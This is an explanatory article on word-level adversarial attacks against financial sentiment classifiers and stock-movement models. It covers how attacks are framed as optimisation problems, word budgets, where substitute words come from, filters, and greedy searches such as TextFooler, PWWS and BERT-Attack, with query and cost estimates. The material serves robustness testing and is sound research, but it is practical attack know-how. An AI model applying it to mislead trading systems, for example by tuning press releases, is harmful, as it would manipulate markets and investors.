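# Word-level adversarial attacks on financial sentiment classifiers

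## What is a word-level attack on a financial sentiment classifier?

A financial sentiment classifier is a program that labels a piece of financial text (such as a news sentence, a passage from a company filing or a social-media post) as positive, negative or neutral. A word-level attack replaces or deletes a few words to change the program's label without changing the label a human reader would give. The program under attack is called the victim model.

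The label matters because investment decisions can depend on it. *Natural language processing in finance* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes trading algorithms that parse news and posts in real time. *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM* (Lipsky, 2026) reports on an asset manager that now uses a large language model to score the forward-looking parts of news.

### From text to label

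Most of these classifiers output three probabilities that add up to one, and the largest determines the label. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, illustrate this with a sentence reporting a 20% decline in quarterly earnings, for which the probabilities are 0.05 for positive, 0.10 for neutral and 0.85 for negative.

Financial sentiment is judged from an investor's standpoint, so the task differs from judging whether a film review is friendly. Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, built the field's standard set of labelled sentences by asking annotators whether the news might move the share price up, down or not at all, going only by what the sentence states. By that standard, "profit was 10 million" is neutral and a rise in profit is positive. The label therefore depends largely on a direction word and what it describes. Mavillonio,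 Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring sentiment news with transformer-based language models*, give the examples of "lower inflation", which is usually good news, and "lower growth", which is bad.

### The victims

The oldest method counts words. A researcher compiles lists of good and bad words (Loughran and McDonald's 2011 dictionary is the usual one in finance), and the program tallies the matches. Aigner (2026), in *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine*, writes out the score that one vendor uses:

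s = (P − 1.2N − 0.4U − 0.3C) / (|T| + 3)

Here P, N, U and C are the numbers of positive, negative, uncertain and lawsuit-related words in the headline, and |T| is the number of distinct words in it. The program limits the score to the range −1 to 1. In the invented headline "Profit drop deeper than expected", "profit" is on Aigner's positive list and "drop" is on the negative one. If the lists contain none of the other words, the score is (1 − 1.2) / 8 = −0.025. If the lists also lack "slide", replacing "drop" with it raises the score to 1/8 = 0.125, which is mildly positive even though the news is still bad. An attacker can find this substitution with only the word lists and some arithmetic.

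FinBERT's output is harder to work out by hand. In *FinBERT*, Araci (2019) started from BERT, a general language model trained to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia. He trained it further on 46,143 Reuters documents and then on labelled financial sentences. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through twelve layers. Each layer recomputes every token's representation as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the text, so changing one word affects the representations of all the others. A last step turns the representation of a marker at the start of the text into the three probabilities. Araci's error analysis shows how much the model relies on words that state a direction, such as "increased". The model labelled a pre-tax loss of 0.3 million euros, against 2.2 million earlier, as negative, though the loss had shrunk. He attributed this type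 of error to the model's failure to compare the two figures when the text has no such word.

A second model is also called FinBERT, which causes some confusion. Yang, Uy and Huang trained it on three collections of financial text and presented it in *FinBERT* (2020). Its sentiment version is usually called FinBERT-tone.

FinGPT is a generative language model. Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) explain in *Can News Predict the Market?* that its developers adapted existing generative models on large collections of financial news, using a method that trains few parameters. The user gives the model a sentence and asks about its sentiment, and the model generates the answer. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 or Claude work the same way without the financial training. Some providers now offer systems that don't generate a written answer. OpenAI's Decisions API and TypeSafe's Jev, the two systems that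 Liu and his co-authors tested, take a text and a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option.

The remaining victim models predict whether a share will go up or down, rather than labelling sentiment, using several days of tweets about the share and its past prices. The best-known word-level attack in finance, presented in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022), targeted three of these models. StockNet condenses each day's tweets and prices into a short list of numbers and predicts the price movement from the sequence of days. FinGRU and FinLSTM do much the same with two older kinds of recurrent network, which process the days one after another.

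### Datasets, and how accurate the victims are

Malo and colleagues built Financial PhraseBank from 4,845 sentences of English-language news about companies listed in Helsinki. Five to eight annotators, from a group of 16 with a business background, labelled each sentence. Twitter Financial News Sentiment contains finance tweets labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. In SEntFiN, each news headline has a separate sentiment label for every company or asset it names, so one headline can be positive for one firm and negative for another. The StockNet dataset pairs 57,533 tweets about 88 stocks, from 2014 to 2016, with the next day's price movement, and excludes days when the price hardly moved.

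Most recent accuracy figures come from PhraseBank, and they depend heavily on which sentences the tester keeps. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) kept only the 2,264 sentences on which all annotators agreed. In *FINSENTLLM*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) also tested the wider set, which includes sentences on which only a bare majority agreed.

| Model | Accuracy | PhraseBank sentences | Tested by |
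|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran–McDonald word list | 64.3% | unanimous | Bisharat and Hean |
| FinBERT-tone | 91.7% | unanimous | Bisharat and Hean |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.6% | unanimous | Bisharat and Hean |
| FinBERT | 97.2% | unanimous | Bisharat and Hean |
| FinBERT | 88.9% | at least half agree | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | at least half agree | Zhang and colleagues |
| Jev | 92% | 1,000 test sentences | Liu and colleagues |
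| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 1,000 test sentences | Liu and colleagues |

Some of these scores overstate how good the model is. About 61% of the unanimous sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score within a few points of the word list. FinBERT was trained for this task on PhraseBank itself, but memorization cannot explain much of its score, because it also scored 97% on unanimous sentences that Araci held out of training. The general-purpose models may also have seen the sentences in training, as Liu and colleagues concede. On sentences from analysts' reports, the kind of text FinBERT-tone was trained on, Liu and colleagues found the reverse order, with FinBERT-tone at 93%, GPT-6 Luna at 81% and Jev at 79%. For FinGPT, Karaoglu and Gowda repeat the developers' own figures, which come from a different test with labels taken from the market: 82.1% for the best version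 of FinGPT and 71.2% for FinBERT.

Predicting whether a price will rise or fall is harder than classifying sentiment. Given only the StockNet tweets, Jev was right 52% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 51%, while always answering "up" would have scored 53%. Xie and colleagues attacked models that also used price data, but they put the best accuracy in that line of work at only about 60%. A flipped prediction from such a model is weaker evidence of damage than a flipped label from FinBERT, because the original prediction was close to chance.

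### Word vectors, loss and gradient

Three ideas from the mathematics of neural networks come up again and again in the design of attacks.

A network computes with numbers, so FinBERT first replaces each token with a word vector, a list of 768 numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so closeness between vectors can roughly indicate closeness in meaning. This approximation is very rough in finance, where "rise" and "fall" occur in the same contexts and can end up with similar vectors even though they are opposites.

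The loss is a single number for how wrong the output is. FinBERT's training uses cross-entropy, which for one text is

L = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. If the correct label is negative and the model gives it 0.85, the loss is 0.16. If the probability sinks to 0.30, the loss climbs to 1.20. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by changing the text.

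The gradient tells the attacker which changes look promising. It is a list of slopes, one for each number in a word vector, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number grows. Write e for the vector of the present word, e′ for the vector of a possible replacement and g for the gradient at e. Then

new loss ≈ old loss + g · (e′ − e)

where the dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. With vectors of only two numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a shift of (0.4, −0.5), the estimated increase is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The attraction is speed. After one pass through the model, the attacker can estimate the effect of every candidate word at every position without trying any of them out. But the estimate is reliable only for very small shifts, and the step from one word to another is seldom small.

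### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f(x) be the label that the victim gives to text x, and y the correct label. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y, and y is still the correct label for x′. Anyone with access to the victim can check the first two conditions by running it, but the third requires human judgment, and people disagree. In the agreement study by Malo and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative sentences, but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral. An attack that changes the victim's label from positive to negative has therefore almost certainly produced an error, while one that changes it from positive to neutral may have produced a label that a fair number of annotators would have chosen anyway.

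Xie and colleagues give an example from Twitter, where a user posted that the mining company BHP was to demerge its noncore assets, with "details expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The attack replaced "filled" with "exercised". Adding the altered copy to StockNet's input changed its prediction for the share from up to down, though no fact about BHP had changed. The new sentence is not good English, and a careful reader would notice. The correct label for a stock-movement model is whatever the price did next, and rewording a tweet in an old dataset cannot change that. The condition about y therefore holds automatically, and the constraint that matters is that the tweet should keep its meaning.

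The BHP case is a concatenation attack because the original tweet stayed in the input and the altered copy was added as a quote tweet. In a manipulation attack, the altered text replaces the original. Xie and colleagues chose concatenation because a Twitter user cannot edit other people's posts. When they ran both attacks against StockNet with one changed word in one tweet, manipulation had a clearly higher attack success rate (the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors). This is expected, because under concatenation the original tweet is still in the input and can counteract the altered copy.

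### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. This is possible for both FinBERTs, which are free to download. With score-based access, the attacker sends in texts and gets back only the probabilities, as a customer of the Decisions API does. Each request is a query, and queries have become very cheap. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, a thousand sentence-length English queries to GPT-6 Luna cost between two and five cents and take about eleven minutes when sent one after another. With hard-label access, the attacker gets back only the final label, and so cannot tell whether a change has lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55 or had no effect.

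An outsider who wants to mislead a particular fund may be unable to query its model, since funds do not give strangers access. The outsider can instead attack a similar model they can access and hope that the same text also misleads the fund's. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists such transfer attacks among the threats to proprietary trading systems.

### Where the boundary lies

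Typos and lookalike characters can also change a label without changing what a person understands, but they alter the spelling. An attacker may write "pr0fit", replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one, or insert an invisible zero-width character. A spelling checker or a clean-up of the character codes can catch many of these changes, but neither catches the replacement of "drop" with "slide", because both words are ordinary.

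A full paraphrase restructures the sentence, so the number of changed words no longer measures how much the attacker has altered it. Language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the attacker inserts an instruction to the model into the text. Prompt injection exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions, whereas the text in a word-level attack is still ordinary financial news.

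People most often confuse word-level attacks with false news. In April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the stock market lost $136 billion in value within a minute. Xie and colleagues cite the episode as a warning to anyone who trades based on social media, but they state that it was not an adversarial attack. The post was false, but a classifier that labelled it as very negative would have been correct.

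### Who could attempt one

Zeng and colleagues observe that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels. The most legitimate of these is a company's own press release. Staff could run each draft through a public copy of FinBERT and keep the wording that scores best, which would amount to a manipulation attack with white-box access to at least one plausible victim model. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary careful drafting.

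An attacker who posts on social media can do less, because they can only add text. Their post must also pass whatever filter the trading system uses to collect relevant messages. Xie and colleagues argue that a near-copy of a relevant tweet has a good chance of passing.

A tester inside the firm has the classifier's parameters, the correct labels and permission to attack it. Xie and colleagues were in much the same position because they attacked models they had trained, so their results apply to an attacker who knows far more about the model than a stranger on Twitter would.

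## Which word changes are allowed, and how is the budget set?

Before searching for a wording that misleads the classifier, an attacker or a tester inside a firm must decide which words may change, what may replace them and how many changes to allow. These rules matter because the same search can succeed on most texts when they are loose but on few when they are strict.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

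Xie and colleagues write the attack as a set of yes-or-no choices. Their victim models read a day's tweets about a share, so the attacker has to pick a tweet, a word in it and a replacement. Each variable is either 0 or 1:

- m_i is 1 if the attacker alters a copy of tweet i.
- z_ij is 1 if word j of tweet i changes.
- u_ijk is 1 if candidate k replaces that word.

Let c be the day's tweets and S(c) the candidate sets for all their words. The altered tweets are

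c′ = (1 − m·z)·c + m·z·u·S(c)

The product m·z equals 1 for a chosen word in a chosen tweet and 0 for every other word. When it equals 0, the second term is zero and the first term keeps the original word. When it equals 1, the first term is zero and the second term gives the replacement from S(c) specified by u.

The attacker looks for the m, z and u that make the victim's loss as large as possible, subject to three limits:

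Σ_i m_i ≤ b_s

Σ_j z_ij ≤ b_w for every tweet i

Σ_k u_ijk = 1 for every word j of every tweet i

Here b_s is the tweet budget and b_w is the word budget. The last line means each chosen word gets exactly one replacement. Suppose both budgets are 1 and the first of two tweets reads "Shares drop after results". If "drop" has the candidates "slide", "dip" and "decline", then m = (1, 0), z_1 = (0, 1, 0, 0) and u_12 = (0, 1, 0) produce "Shares dip after results".

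Xie and colleagues let the attacker alter only the current day's tweets, because an attacker cannot post tweets with past dates. They assume the attacker cannot change the price data, because it comes from public records. A concatenation attack adds the altered tweet c′ to the input alongside the original c, while a manipulation attack replaces c with c′. A classifier that labels one sentence at a time has only one text to attack, so m, which selects the tweets to attack, is not needed.

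The same formula covers deletion if the only candidate for every word is the padding token, a meaningless filler that language models use to bring short texts up to a common length. Then u is fixed, and the attacker chooses only m and z. However, padding leaves the later words where they were, whereas a real deletion moves them forward. This can affect a model such as FinBERT, which also uses each token's position, so a tester should confirm the result on the text with the word removed.

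None of the three limits is based on meaning. If S(c) includes "rise" as a replacement for "fall", the best solution may be to reverse the news, so the candidate sets have to exclude such replacements.

### How many variants there are

Take a sentence of 20 words with 10 candidates for each. To change exactly k words, the attacker chooses k positions and then one candidate at each, which gives

C(20, k) × 10^k

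variants, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of 20. For deletion the factor 10^k disappears.

| Words changed | Variants by substitution | Variants by deletion | Time to try every substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 19,000 | 190 | 3.5 hours |
| 3 | 1,140,000 | 1,140 | 9 days |

The times assume that queries are sent one after another at the speed Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Luna. At their prices, trying all the three-word substitutions on one short sentence would cost between $23 and $57, so a patient attacker could do it. With four substitutions, the count exceeds 48 million and the time is about a year.

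For longer texts, exhaustive search becomes impractical at far fewer substitutions. An 885-word article has about 115 billion variants with exactly three substitutions. With no limit on the number of changes, even the 20-word sentence has 11^20 versions, or about 7 × 10^20, because each word can stay the same or be replaced by one of ten alternatives.

### Counts, percentages and distances

For a ten-word headline, a one-word budget and a 10% budget are the same, but in a 10,000-word filing, 10% allows a thousand changes, enough to rewrite several pages. Percentages are also awkward for very short texts. A 15% budget for a 12-word sentence is 1.8 words, so the attacker gets one change or two depending on how it is rounded.

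Evidence from general text suggests that long documents don't need budgets in proportion to their length. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack on versions of BERT trained to classify news and reviews. It capped the changes at a percentage of the words that most affected the classifier's output. On average, the attack changed 15.4% of the words in 43-word news items, 4.4% in 215-word film reviews and 1.1% in 885-word articles, or about seven, nine and ten words. TextFooler, presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), has no cap on the number of words, and it changed 11.7% of the same long articles, or about 104 words each. For these articles, a 10% budget would have been far more than BERT-ATTACK needed and slightly less than TextFooler used on average.

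For filings, therefore, a limit on the number of changed words is more informative than a limit on the percentage. FinBERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so a program has to split a filing into passages anyway, and a tester can set the limit per passage.

Percentages from different studies may also refer to different totals. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), which tests a detector of machine-written text, gives its substitution rate as a share of the *eligible* words. If only 8 words of a 20-word sentence are eligible, replacing a quarter of them changes 10% of the sentence. Word counts and token counts also differ. Cioboata and Bildea's *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) shows that FinBERT splits "Österreichische" into five tokens. The distinction hardly matters for common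 financial nouns. When Cioboata and Bildea swapped words such as "profit" and "loss", the number of tokens stayed the same in 96% of cases.

Some studies limit something other than the number of words. Jin and colleagues require the similarity between the old and new text to stay above a threshold. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a distance instead. A separate language model turns each text into a vector, and a candidate text x′ is valid if

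‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ η

where e(x) is the vector for text x and η is the budget. The attacker then checks a finite list of candidates against this limit. A candidate that flips the label proves that the victim is vulnerable within the budget, but failure to find one proves little, since the list may have missed it. A distance budget also depends on the separate model's sense of meaning. If that model places "profit rose" close to "profit fell", the reversed sentence fits inside a small budget.

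*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) sets no limit on the number of changed words and lets every word be replaced by any member of its candidate set. This suits a defender who wants a guarantee, because if the label stays the same for all the resulting texts, it also stays the same under any smaller word budget.

### Where the candidates come from

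The simplest way to find candidate replacements for a word is to take the few words whose vectors are closest to its own, sometimes only those within a fixed distance. Xie and colleagues built their candidate sets this way from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors.

GloVe vectors reflect shared contexts, so they mix synonyms with opposites. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors with the help of synonym and antonym lists. It measures the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and then lowers the sum of three costs:

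- Each antonym pair costs max(0, 1 − d), which reaches zero when the vectors stand at right angles.
- Each synonym pair costs d, so the vectors move together.
- Each pair of former neighbours costs max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance, so that the rest of the map stays largely intact.

If "rise" and "fall" start with a cosine of 0.8, their distance is 0.2 and the antonym penalty is 0.8. The adjustment pushes them apart until that penalty reaches zero or the other two penalties outweigh it. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer contains either opposite, but it does contain "afford", which is not a synonym.

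For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, using the counter-fitted word vectors from Mrkšić and colleagues. They took their vocabulary from film and television subtitles and their 12,802 antonym pairs from general dictionaries, which may not contain financial opposites such as an earnings "beat" and a "miss". Counter-fitting sometimes separates unlisted pairs through their neighbours, but it would be safer to add the financial pairs. Mrkšić and colleagues did the equivalent for restaurant searches, and a full run of counter-fitting took less than two minutes on a laptop.

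Dictionaries avoid the problem of shared contexts. WordNet, an English database, groups words into synonym sets, one for each sense. HowNet, a Chinese and English database, describes each sense by small units of meaning called sememes, and an attacker can treat words with the same sememes as substitutes. Neither database shows which sense a word has in a particular sentence, so a program has to determine the sense or accept candidates for all of them.

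A masked language model such as BERT does use the surrounding sentence, from which it predicts hidden words. Li and colleagues take its most probable predictions at each position as candidates. They leave the original word visible because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", the model might as easily predict "dog". Even with the word visible, the model tends to predict words that fit the sentence, and opposites often fit perfectly. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues therefore use a dictionary to remove antonyms, but they concede that some opposites and irrelevant words remain.

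*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) allows a rare comparison of these sources on financial text. The victim was a small language model trained on financial news, attacked on 159 short sentences from Financial PhraseBank. With the same search and up to 50 candidates per word, language-model candidates succeeded on 60.4% of the sentences and counter-fitted ones on 50.9%. On film reviews, language-model candidates had the lower success rate, at 65.2% against 67.7%. One possible reason is that the model proposing the candidates handles financial phrasing better. Another is that it more often proposes words that fit the sentence but change the facts it reports.

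The type of change allowed made a bigger difference. In another pair of attacks, both with 25 candidates and the same search, success on PhraseBank rose from 69.2% to 91.2% when the attacker could also insert and delete words. But human readers judged that only about half of the altered sentences they checked from the attack with insertions and deletions kept their original label.

### Filters

Most attacks pass candidate replacements through several filters. *TextAttack* (2020) describes a widely used library of attacks whose filters include checks on the part of speech, the distance between word vectors and the similarity of whole sentences. The part-of-speech check would reject "afford" as a replacement for "expensive", because it puts a verb in place of an adjective.

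Attackers also bar changes to stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to make sentences ungrammatical. Jin and colleagues took their stop words from two software packages, one of which was NLTK. NLTK's English list contains "up", "down", "above" and "below". This is useful in finance because an attack cannot change guidance "above expectations" to guidance "below expectations", although it can still replace "rose" and "fell".

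Sentence similarity is a limited safeguard against changes in meaning. Roth and colleagues require a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new sentence vectors, but a sentence with one reversed verb shares all its other words with the original and may well pass. They also use a second model to estimate the probability that the new sentence contradicts the old one, and reject the change if it reaches 0.2. This check is much better suited to financial text. They also had to ban opening or closing phrases such as "however", because their attack, a model trained to write paraphrases, had learned to soften sentences with them.

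Similarity thresholds vary widely. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) requires a cosine of 0.9 between the old and new word, compared with TextFooler's 0.7. It also requires a score of 0.9 on a separate measure of sentence similarity. When *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed fail to preserve meaning, and conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack literature implies. Both results concern general text, but loose filters can fail in more ways on financial text.

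### Words that change their meaning in finance

For the headline "Neste Oil reports operating profit rose to EUR 145m from EUR 112m", plain word vectors may well produce "fell" as a substitute for "rose", and so may a masked language model, because the sentence remains fluent. "Fell" also passes the part-of-speech filter. A synonym dictionary would not list it, and counter-fitted vectors should exclude it, provided the antonym list covers past tenses as well as "rise" and "fall". If every filter fails, a careful reader can still detect the change from the figures.

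"Narrowed" is harder because its proper substitutes depend on the noun. "Improved" could replace it when a loss narrowed, but would reverse the meaning when a profit margin narrowed. "Fell" fits both of those cases but may be wrong for a profit forecast, because a company that narrows its forecast has given a tighter range, which may be no lower than the old one. A candidate set built for the word "narrowed" alone cannot reflect these differences.

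Swapping the noun can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Cioboata and Bildea changed "earnings dropped" to "losses dropped", which turns bad news into good news. They did this deliberately, using a dictionary that pairs "profit" with "loss" and "revenue" with "cost", to test whether FinBERT would change its label. They count an *unchanged* label as a success, so their success rate can't be compared with the attack success rate used elsewhere. Their dictionary is also a useful list of swaps to forbid in an ordinary attack.

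Sources of substitute words can mishandle technical terms in different ways. In accounts, a "liability" is an obligation such as a debt, and a "charge" is an expense, but dictionaries and word vectors can offer "handicap" and "accusation", which fit the everyday senses. A masked language model would be more likely to keep to business language, but it might change "restructuring charge" to "restructuring plan", which is not an expense.

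The ten altered tweets that Xie and colleagues print show that plain GloVe neighbours can distort trading language. "Top Buy Stocks" became "Top unsettled Stocks", which removes the recommendation. "Breakout time", when a price moves out of its recent range, became "appealing time", and "Mover and Shakers" became "Shoulder and Shakers". A trader would not accept any of these replacements as synonyms. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) considered the specialised language of finance enough of an obstacle that they had GPT-4o write the altered texts under detailed instructions.

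### Numbers, tickers and company names

An attack that aims to preserve meaning has to leave figures and company names alone, because changing either makes the report false. It also has to leave tickers, the short codes for shares, unchanged. If an attacker replaces a ticker, the tweet is about another company and may never reach the intended model. The tickers are intact in all ten printed tweets.

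This protection prevents the attack from changing a large part of many financial sentences. PhraseBank contains the sentence "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million", which has 12 words if each number and currency code counts as one. Six of them belong to the two amounts, and "the", "to" and "from" are stop words, so the attack can change only "net", "sales" and "decreased". With ten candidates per word, the number of single substitutions drops from 120 to 30, and the number of double substitutions from 6,600 to 300.

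Even that overstates what can safely change, because "net sales" is an accounting term for sales after returns and discounts, and changing either word may change the quantity reported. That leaves "decreased", which states the direction. It has a few safe substitutes, such as "declined" and "fell", but its opposite is also among the most likely candidates when substitutes are chosen with plain word vectors. Deleting "decreased" makes the sentence ungrammatical, although the two amounts still show that sales went down.

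## How does greedy search choose the words?

Greedy search chooses replacements one word at a time and doesn't revisit earlier choices, so it tests only about 50 texts for a 20-word sentence instead of all 1,140,000 three-word substitutions. The basic method needs score-based access because it compares the probabilities that the victim classifier returns for slightly different texts.

### TextFooler step by step

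The best-known greedy attack is TextFooler, which newer attacks still use as a baseline. Jin and colleagues begin with a word-importance ranking. The program deletes each word in turn, sends the victim the rest of the text and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

I(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

Here x is the text, y its correct label and w the deleted word. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then sorts the words from highest to lowest score and discards stop words.

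Next it takes the top word, collects the candidates that pass its filters and queries the victim with each of them in place. What it does then depends on the results:

- If any candidates flip the label, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops.
- If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and goes on to the next word.
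- If no candidate lowers the probability at all, it leaves the word alone and goes on.

The attack fails if the list of words runs out first. A tester can also stop the attack after a set number of word changes. The same ranking also works for a deletion attack, in which the attacker removes words in ranked order and queries the victim model after each removal.

### A worked example

The invented headline "Acme profit slipped on weak demand" has the correct label "negative", and the victim gives that label a probability of 0.92 (all probabilities in this example are also invented). The tester protects the company name, and "on" is a stop word, which leaves four words to rank.

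| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| slipped | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| weak | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| profit | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| demand | 0.90 | 0.02 |

TextFooler starts with "slipped". The candidates "slid", "dipped" and "eased" bring the probability to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.62. None of them flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "eased", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "weak". With "eased" in place, "sluggish" gives 0.57, "subdued" 0.44 and "soft" 0.41. With "subdued" and "soft", "neutral" becomes the most probable label, at 0.47 and 0.50.

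Either word would work, so TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence more similar to the original. If the similarity is 0.93 with "subdued" and 0.91 with "soft", the result is "Acme profit eased on subdued demand". Profit still fell, so the correct label is still negative. The attack took 11 queries: one for the original headline, four for the deletions and six for the candidates.

For n words, k candidates per word and a budget of b words, the count is at most

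1 + n + b × k

For a sentence of 20 words, with 10 candidates per word and a budget of three replacements, greedy search needs 51 queries. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Luna, the attack would take about half a minute, compared with nine days for the exhaustive search.

Jin and colleagues needed more queries than that in practice because they allowed up to 50 candidates per word and any number of word changes. On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler used 166 queries per review and cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, an attack success rate of about 87%.

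### What PWWS and BERT-Attack change

A word can matter a great deal to the victim and still have no useful substitute. If every candidate for "slipped" had left the probability near 0.90, its high importance score would only have cost TextFooler some queries. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore find the best substitute for every word first and decide afterwards which words to replace. Their attack, PWWS, gives each position i the score

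H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

ΔP_i is how much the correct label's probability falls when the best candidate replaces word i. The word's saliency, S_i, is how much that probability falls when an unknown-word marker replaces the word instead. The softmax turns the saliencies into weights that add up to one, each proportional to e^(S_i). PWWS then replaces words in descending order of H until the predicted label changes.

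The weights differ fairly little from word to word. If the saliencies of "slipped" and "weak" are 0.37 and 0.14, the weight of "slipped" is only e^0.23, or about 1.26, times that of "weak". The ranking of the words therefore depends mostly on the effect of their actual substitutes.

Ren and colleagues compared three orders for replacing words in film reviews, using the same candidates and a convolutional network, an older type of classifier that reads short windows of words. Going through the review from start to finish changed 15.1% of the words, ordering by saliency alone changed 14.4%, and PWWS changed only 3.8%. The network's accuracy fell to 10.0%, 9.6% and 5.5% respectively. A good order therefore mainly reduces the number of changes, which helps an attacker who can change only a few words. However, PWWS tests every candidate at every position, which takes 221 queries for the 20-word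 sentence before it tries any combination. PWWS also swaps names of people, places and organisations for others of the same kind, and a tester working on financial news would have to switch that off.

BERT-Attack is closer to TextFooler. Li and colleagues replace each word with a mask token instead of deleting it, so the other words keep their positions. They then measure how far the correct label's logit falls, which is the raw score the softmax uses to compute the probability. Their program also stops at the first candidate that flips the label. On the Acme headline, it would have accepted "soft" if it had tried that word before "subdued".

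Li and colleagues measured the average number of queries per text in attacks on versions of BERT. The genetic search in the last column is an older alternative to greedy search that evolves a population of altered texts.

| Texts | Average words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items | 43 | 213 | 357 | 3,495 |
| Film reviews | 215 | 454 | 1,134 | 6,493 |
| Long articles | 885 | 1,558 | 4,403 | 28,508 |

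The attacks with smaller counts were no less successful. On the film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 11.4% under BERT-Attack, 13.6% under TextFooler and 45.7% under genetic search, although the genetic search figures for film reviews and long articles come from only 50 texts each.

### Where greedy search fails

Financial headlines often give the same bad news twice. Suppose a victim model assigns "Profit plunged and sales slumped after strike" probabilities of 0.95 for negative and 0.04 for neutral. Changing "plunged" to "declined" moves them only to 0.94 and 0.05, because "slumped" is enough to keep the label negative. Changing "slumped" to "dipped" has the same small effect. Making both changes lowers negative to 0.40 and raises neutral to 0.55, which flips the label.

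With a budget of two words, TextFooler can miss this pair. If deleting "strike" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.88, TextFooler ranks "strike" first. It then replaces "strike" with "walkout", which lowers the probability only slightly, and the one remaining change isn't enough to flip the label.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, worked out a condition that rules such cases out. Let f(S) be the highest score that the attacker can obtain for a chosen wrong label by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set T and every word i outside T,

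f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)

This is a form of diminishing returns, where changing a given word never helps more after other words have changed than it would have before. The headline is a counterexample, because changing "slumped" adds 0.01 to the probability of "neutral" on its own but 0.50 once "plunged" has changed.

If f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in f. Suppose the best set has b words. Because f has diminishing returns, adding at least one of those words at any step would close at least 1/b of the remaining gap between the current value of f and its value for the best set. Greedy search picks a word that does at least as well, so after b steps at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e.

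For b = 3, greedy search falls short of the best possible increase by at most 30%. If the best three changes would raise the wrong label's score by 0.60, greedy search raises it by at least 0.42, which may still not be enough to flip the label.

The guarantee applies to a search that compares all the remaining words at every step. Making three replacements this way in the 20-word sentence takes 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 queries, even if the search doesn't change earlier replacements. TextFooler ranks the words only once, so the guarantee would not cover it even if the victim model were submodular.

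Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simple networks. The first is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows, no negative weights in its last layer, and no softmax. For this network, the proof assumes that the attacker uses only replacements that don't lower the output of any filter. The second is a recurrent network that carries a single number from word to word, with positive weights and an activation function that rises more and more slowly as its input grows.

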